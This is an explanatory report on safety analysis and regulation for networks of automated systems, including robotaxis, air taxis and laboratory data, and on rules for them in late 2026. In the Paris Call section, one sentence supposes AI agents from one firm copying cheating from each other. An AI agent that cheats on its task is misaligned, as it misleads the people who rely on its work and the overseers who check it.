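| Federal vehicle regulator | Set vehicle standards, order recalls, grant exemptions | Crash reports, complaints | A standard for how whole fleets behave |
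| State agencies | Grant, limit or suspend permits | Reports from each firm | A live count of stopped cars across all firms |
| City police, fire and transport staff | Direct traffic, close streets | Calls from crews on the street | A reliable way to make every firm move its cars |
| Insurers | Change premiums, refuse cover | Claims | Information about delays that lead to no claim |
| Standards bodies | Publish common messages and procedures | Comments from member firms | Power to make firms adopt them |
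| Each firm's managers | Add, hold or withdraw cars | Data from their own cars and remote staff | Information about rival fleets |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire closes a main road and the best way round is a side street with room for 40 cars. Two unconnected firms each have 30 autonomous cars nearby, and each firm's software sends all of them down the side street. Managers at each firm count only their own 30 cars, which would fit, but 60 cars are trying to use the street and a fire engine can't get through.

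Each firm could report to a shared counter how many cars it has on each street, without revealing anything about its software. Alternatively, the city could limit each firm to 20 cars on the street, which requires no exchange of data but wastes space whenever one firm has no cars nearby. In both cases, somebody has to be responsible for the total number of cars.

Differences between firms make the city's job harder. US Senator Markey (2026) asked the federal regulator to investigate the remote staff who help driverless cars in difficult situations. His inquiry had found that policies, standards and qualifications for these staff vary widely between firms. A police officer who has learned how one firm's staff respond therefore can't assume that another firm's staff will respond the same way.

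### Who should keep air taxis apart

Air taxis are aircraft that carry passengers or cargo on demand within a city. Designers of air taxi networks have to decide, before most of the aircraft are flying, who will coordinate traffic. In *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, Poh (2025) uses STPA to compare the options. Poh, Leveson and Natasha Neogi of NASA published part of the comparison in 2024.

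Poh starts with a very simple control structure in which air traffic management is a single box. In one loss scenario, it receives a warning of a possible collision but is too busy with other conflicts to respond. Poh turns scenarios like this into requirements, such as admitting only as many aircraft as the system can manage. The requirements then lead to five responsibilities, which at this stage belong to nobody:

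- finding and resolving conflicts between flight paths
- making sure there is enough capacity
- keeping alternative routes available
- controlling entry to the airspace
- maintaining a record of where each aircraft is and where it plans to go.

A second STPA of this more detailed design produced 55 scenarios. Poh judged that the choice of who does which job could help with 28 of them. In 21 of these, it seemed better to let the aircraft resolve conflicts, alone or together with the ground. In five it seemed better to leave this to the ground alone, and in two to whoever keeps alternative routes available. These counts aren't enough to decide who should resolve conflicts, because one of the five scenarios might occur far more often than all of the 21.

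Poh then compared two designs that differ only in who resolves conflicts. In the centralised design, air traffic management on the ground resolves them, much as it does today. In the decentralised design, the aircraft agree on a solution among themselves. The comparison produced 19 criteria, some of which appear below, simplified.

| Situation | Better placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A few separate conflicts in quiet airspace | Aircraft | Each group can resolve its own conflict at the same time |
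| Dense traffic or fast-changing conditions | Ground | It has information about the whole airspace and needs nobody's agreement |
| A newly built crane near the route | Aircraft | Their sensors can detect it directly, while the ground has to wait for a report |
| A flight that needs priority | Ground | It can make others give way, while aircraft may protect their own routes |
| A computer or radio failure | Aircraft | The others can still avoid an aircraft that stops communicating |

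Priority matters most when the aircraft belong to competing firms. Poh assumes that air traffic management will treat all users fairly, which is plausible for a public body. The air taxi company Wisk describes three options for keeping aircraft apart, one of which gives a third-party service provider the main responsibility. If that provider also ran air taxis, or depended on one large customer, somebody would have to check that it treated users fairly.

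The comparison also leaves out decentralised traffic with mixed rules. Xue (2020), in the NASA simulation study *Urban Air Mobility Conflict Resolution*, separates this from decentralised traffic with uniform rules. Mixed rules caused the trouble between the two delivery drones at the rooftop pad.

#### What the comparison adds to simulation

*A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures* (Poh, 2025), a set of workshop slides, reports that earlier studies had found only nine of the 19 benefits and tradeoffs, and that none of those nine concerned feedback. This supports using STPA early in a design, but Poh did the counting, and the thesis considers only a limited number of earlier studies.

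Simulations can estimate how much a difference between designs affects safety, which STPA cannot. The thesis quotes one study in which the decentralised design had 229 per cent more collisions than the centralised one. In another, aircraft came too close in 3.4 per cent of scenarios under decentralised control and 3.2 per cent under centralised control. STPA explains why aircraft might resolve conflicts more slowly when they must agree with each other, but a designer needs a simulation to estimate how much the delay would change the number of collisions.

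#### Sharing the job

Air taxi traffic would be hard to predict, so Poh proposes a third design in which either the ground or the aircraft can resolve a conflict, depending on conditions. This creates an overlap area like the one that led to the Überlingen collision.

Poh uses that accident to refine the shared design, dividing conflict resolution into six responsibilities. These include deciding who will handle each conflict, choosing between contradictory solutions, and making sure someone has resolved the conflict.

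The party that decides who will handle a conflict can start resolving it immediately, while the other has to wait for the decision. In a hypothetical example, two aircraft detect each other 2 kilometres apart while closing at 100 metres per second, which gives them 20 seconds to avoid a collision. If they need 8 seconds to get permission from ground control, they have only 12 left to agree on a manoeuvre and carry it out. If the aircraft decide who handles conflicts instead, ground control has a similar delay when it detects a conflict first.

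Poh lists the tradeoffs between these two arrangements without choosing one. Designers who find sharing too risky can return to one of the earlier designs, because each decision can be traced to the scenarios behind it. The work so far is a paper design for collision avoidance, so it can't show that sharing would be safer in practice.

### The American laboratory data study

Poh could give difficult jobs to an air traffic authority, but the 2023 laboratory data study dealt with a network that has no such authority. American laboratories analyse more than 12 billion clinical tests a year, and the main federal programme for laboratory quality covers about 320,000 laboratories. An order may pass from a doctor's record system to a laboratory's computer and then to a testing machine, and the result has to travel back. Different companies may supply the parts, and several agencies regulate them.

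Powell and colleagues did the study for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They interviewed 50 people over a year from nine groups, including regulators, software companies, laboratories, doctors and patients. They used the interviews to draw a safety control structure and considered two hazards: patients receiving less than acceptable care, and people losing trust in laboratory data. Participants in the system then reviewed the unsafe actions and scenarios to judge whether they were realistic and important.

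None of the people interviewed understood the whole network in detail. Laboratories name and code their tests differently, and a positive result may appear as "confirmed", "detected" or "screen positive". Strong rules cover some parts of the system, but few cover how the parts interact. For example, no adequate mechanism ensured that doctors received results. Each agency has duties set by Congress or its parent department, which limit the rules it can add.

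The report's summary numbers 13 recommendations, although MIT's abstract mentions 12. Several of them fill gaps in responsibility, authority or feedback:

- Make someone responsible for data exchanges between parts of the system that different agencies regulate.
- Give an agency oversight of the safety of health software, including the power to limit contract clauses that protect software suppliers from liability.
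- Create a national database of safety problems with health software, including cases where a confusing design may have led to a "user error".

#### Whether anyone adopted the recommendations

In January 2024, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2024) presented *Application of STPA to the U.S. Diagnostic Laboratory Data Ecosystem* to an industry team working on laboratory data. Members of SHIELD, an initiative to improve laboratory data, discussed the study that same week. The available evidence does not show that anyone has adopted it.

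In APHL's *2024-01-09 SHIELD Topic#2 Meeting Notes* (2024), one participant argued that the bodies that write data standards already had well-established feedback and that the real problem was adoption. An FDA participant replied that the people interviewed for the study had said they lacked feedback. Both could be right if the standards bodies collect comments but the people who send them never find out what happened.

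Later federal work overlaps with the study, but the overlap doesn't show that the study influenced it. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, prepared *Laboratory Data Standards for Interoperability* because a 2023 spending law required a report. The FDA says that its SHIELD team is working on a platform to improve the quality of laboratory data. The platform might help with some of the problems, but it doesn't give an agency responsibility for the gaps.

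The group's July 2024 study of home and bedside tests found similar gaps in oversight. It covers different kinds of testing and came out less than a year after the first study, so it doesn't show that officials ignored the earlier recommendations.

Powell and colleagues acknowledge that people in healthcare already knew about the problems. The first six recommendations were for SHIELD, which can bring agencies and companies together. But Congress and the agencies' parent department set the limits of each agency's duties, so SHIELD could not close the regulatory gaps alone. STPA gave the people who could close them a more detailed case for doing so.

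### What the law covers in late 2026

#### American rules for automated vehicles

In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle regulator, issued a public warning about driverless vehicles that interfere with emergency crews, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In its letter, NHTSA calls this a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

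The letter covers an interaction between a firm's cars and a public service. It puts pressure on developers, but it isn't a standard that a car can pass or fail, which NHTSA plans to write. According to the federal list of planned rules published by OMB, the White House budget office, the agency intends to define the driving skills an automated vehicle needs, test them in repeatable ways, and look for measures that predict and track safety. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

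A December report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), describes a test programme, already in development, that surrounds the vehicle under test with many controllable cars and pedestrians. NHTSA has tried junction scenarios with several companies at its own site. These tests could show how one car responds to complicated traffic, but not what happens when hundreds of cars request remote assistance at once. Testers could cover more by putting two firms' cars, each running its own software, at the same junction, then simulating a surge in requests to both firms' remote staff.

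NHTSA has also proposed changing six safety standards that assume a car has manual controls. The final rule was still pending in early December. Until it takes effect, a company can seek an exemption for a vehicle that doesn't meet the current standards. In July, NHTSA approved paid rides in Zoox's robotaxis, which have no steering wheel, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years but still needs state and local approval.

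That limit constrains each firm's fleet separately. Four firms with permission for 2,500 cars each could together run 10,000, and the individual limits wouldn't keep them from concentrating in the same city. Exemptions do let the regulator respond to change. In a notice about the process, NHTSA says that fixed conditions don't suit automated vehicles whose operations evolve, and that it has adopted more flexible oversight. It could require firms to share counts of stopped cars as a condition of an exemption, although its published reasons concern each applicant's own vehicles.

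#### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act mostly leaves cars themselves to the EU's vehicle approval laws.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

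Under the Act, developers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities and make high-risk systems resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. A developer must therefore consider how another firm's system could disturb its own, but nobody has to analyse how several compliant systems behave together. The Act also leaves out most conventional automation, because software that only follows rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI. Amazon's DNS programs and the protective devices that disconnected Spanish generators would probably fall outside it.

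#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

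Sharing alerts would create feedback between rival firms, which is largely missing from the American vehicle rules and the AI Act. If one firm found that its agents copied cheating from each other, others could check their own agents before the same thing happened. But an alert comes after an incident, and the Call gives nobody the authority to make other firms respond. Google, the United States and China did not sign it.

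### Safety cases and certification

Many regulators ask developers for a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer makes claims such as "the car will stop for a pedestrian", supports each one with tests or analysis, and submits the argument for review.

Leveson objects to relying on this kind of assurance after most of the design is finished. In her view, systems with millions of lines of software are too complex to check at that stage, and changing them is expensive and likely to create new problems. Everyone involved is therefore under pressure not to find anything serious. They end up trying to show that the system is safe, and reviewers accept unsafe designs.

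Leveson's example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that crashed near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the assurance work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than on finding dangerous features. Leveson wants engineers to start from hazards, derive requirements before a detailed design exists, and gather evidence as they make each decision.

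This is a strong criticism of late and biased safety cases, but developers can begin a safety case early. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases in a shorter, clearer form and calling them "risk cases". A written argument also gives outsiders definite claims to attack, which a list of several hundred loss scenarios does not. Developers can misuse STPA in the same way, as the NRC staff feared. A regulator could reduce the bias in either method by having a separate team look for reasons the system is unsafe.

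Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, shows how hard it is to check a finished product. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla certified this one without applying for an exemption. IT之家 reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into that decision in September 2026, the same week Tesla began carrying passengers in the car in Austin. The company had until 30 October to reply. By early December no outcome was public, and Tesla had expanded the service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami.

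Networks add a problem that starting early doesn't solve. Each firm's safety case depends on assumptions about the machines around its own. If an update makes one firm's cars brake later, a rival's safety case may become wrong even though the rival has changed nothing. Somebody would have to keep a list of the assumptions firms make about each other and tell them when one stops being true. A city or state could require this as a condition of a permit, but no individual firm has much reason to do it for everyone else.

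### Objections to coordinating a network

#### Nobody has authority over all of it

Critics can reasonably object that a control structure with a coordinator at the top is unrealistic for many networks. Power grids cross borders, and AI agents from different countries can meet on any website. The laboratory study also shows that analysts can recommend a controller that no one is obliged to create.

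A network can be safe without a single body in charge if someone is responsible for each safety constraint. Whoever controls something that all the firms need can make safe behaviour a condition of using it. The owner of the rooftop pad could do this for drones, and a city could admit robotaxis to a crowded district only if their operators report how many cars they have there.

Local ownership works best where there is a physical place to control, and less well for software agents, which may have no common entry point. A patchwork of local owners also creates boundary areas, such as a street between two districts with different rules. Having a single owner doesn't guarantee that every job gets done either. A 2025 study of health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, summarised by MIT, found inadequate oversight and clinical rules that nobody owned.

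#### A central controller is a single point of failure

Poh's comparison supports this worry. If air traffic management alone resolves conflicts and its computer or radio fails, no one else is responsible for resolving them. The aircraft could take over, but the same comparison found that they coordinate worst in dense traffic, where ground control would be most useful.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ground system can safely manage 60 aircraft in an area, but the aircraft can manage only 25 without it. If 60 are flying when the ground system fails, they have to coordinate more than twice the traffic they can handle. Designers could admit only 25 aircraft and give up more than half the capacity. Or they could admit more and give each aircraft a separate escape route and landing place that it can use without negotiating. Regulators would then have to test that arrangement with the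 ground system switched off.

The objection is much weaker against a coordinator that sets rules in advance. If the office that chose the landing order for a rooftop pad closes for a day, the drones can still follow the order. But a bad rule can affect every firm at once, so the coordinator should try new rules on a small part of the network first.

#### Rivals will not share their designs

Firms have good commercial reasons to keep their software secret and, as the specialists in the FAA project warned, to keep quiet about new hazards. A regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure may therefore get the least information from the firms with the most hazards to report.

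Much of the necessary information concerns behaviour rather than design. Two firms can test their cars together to find out whether the cars block each other at a junction, without seeing each other's code. NHTSA did not name the companies in its junction trials, which suggests that some firms will take part if they are not named. A regulator could also collect confidential details from each firm and tell the others only about the conflict it found.

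Joint tests cover only the situations testers thought to try, and an update can make the results out of date. Analysts using STPA can look for a wider range of conflicts, but only if firms describe their systems. Firms are unlikely to do this for a rival's benefit unless their permits require it. For safety-critical interactions, a regulator with the power to refuse a permit is therefore a better starting point than a voluntary agreement.
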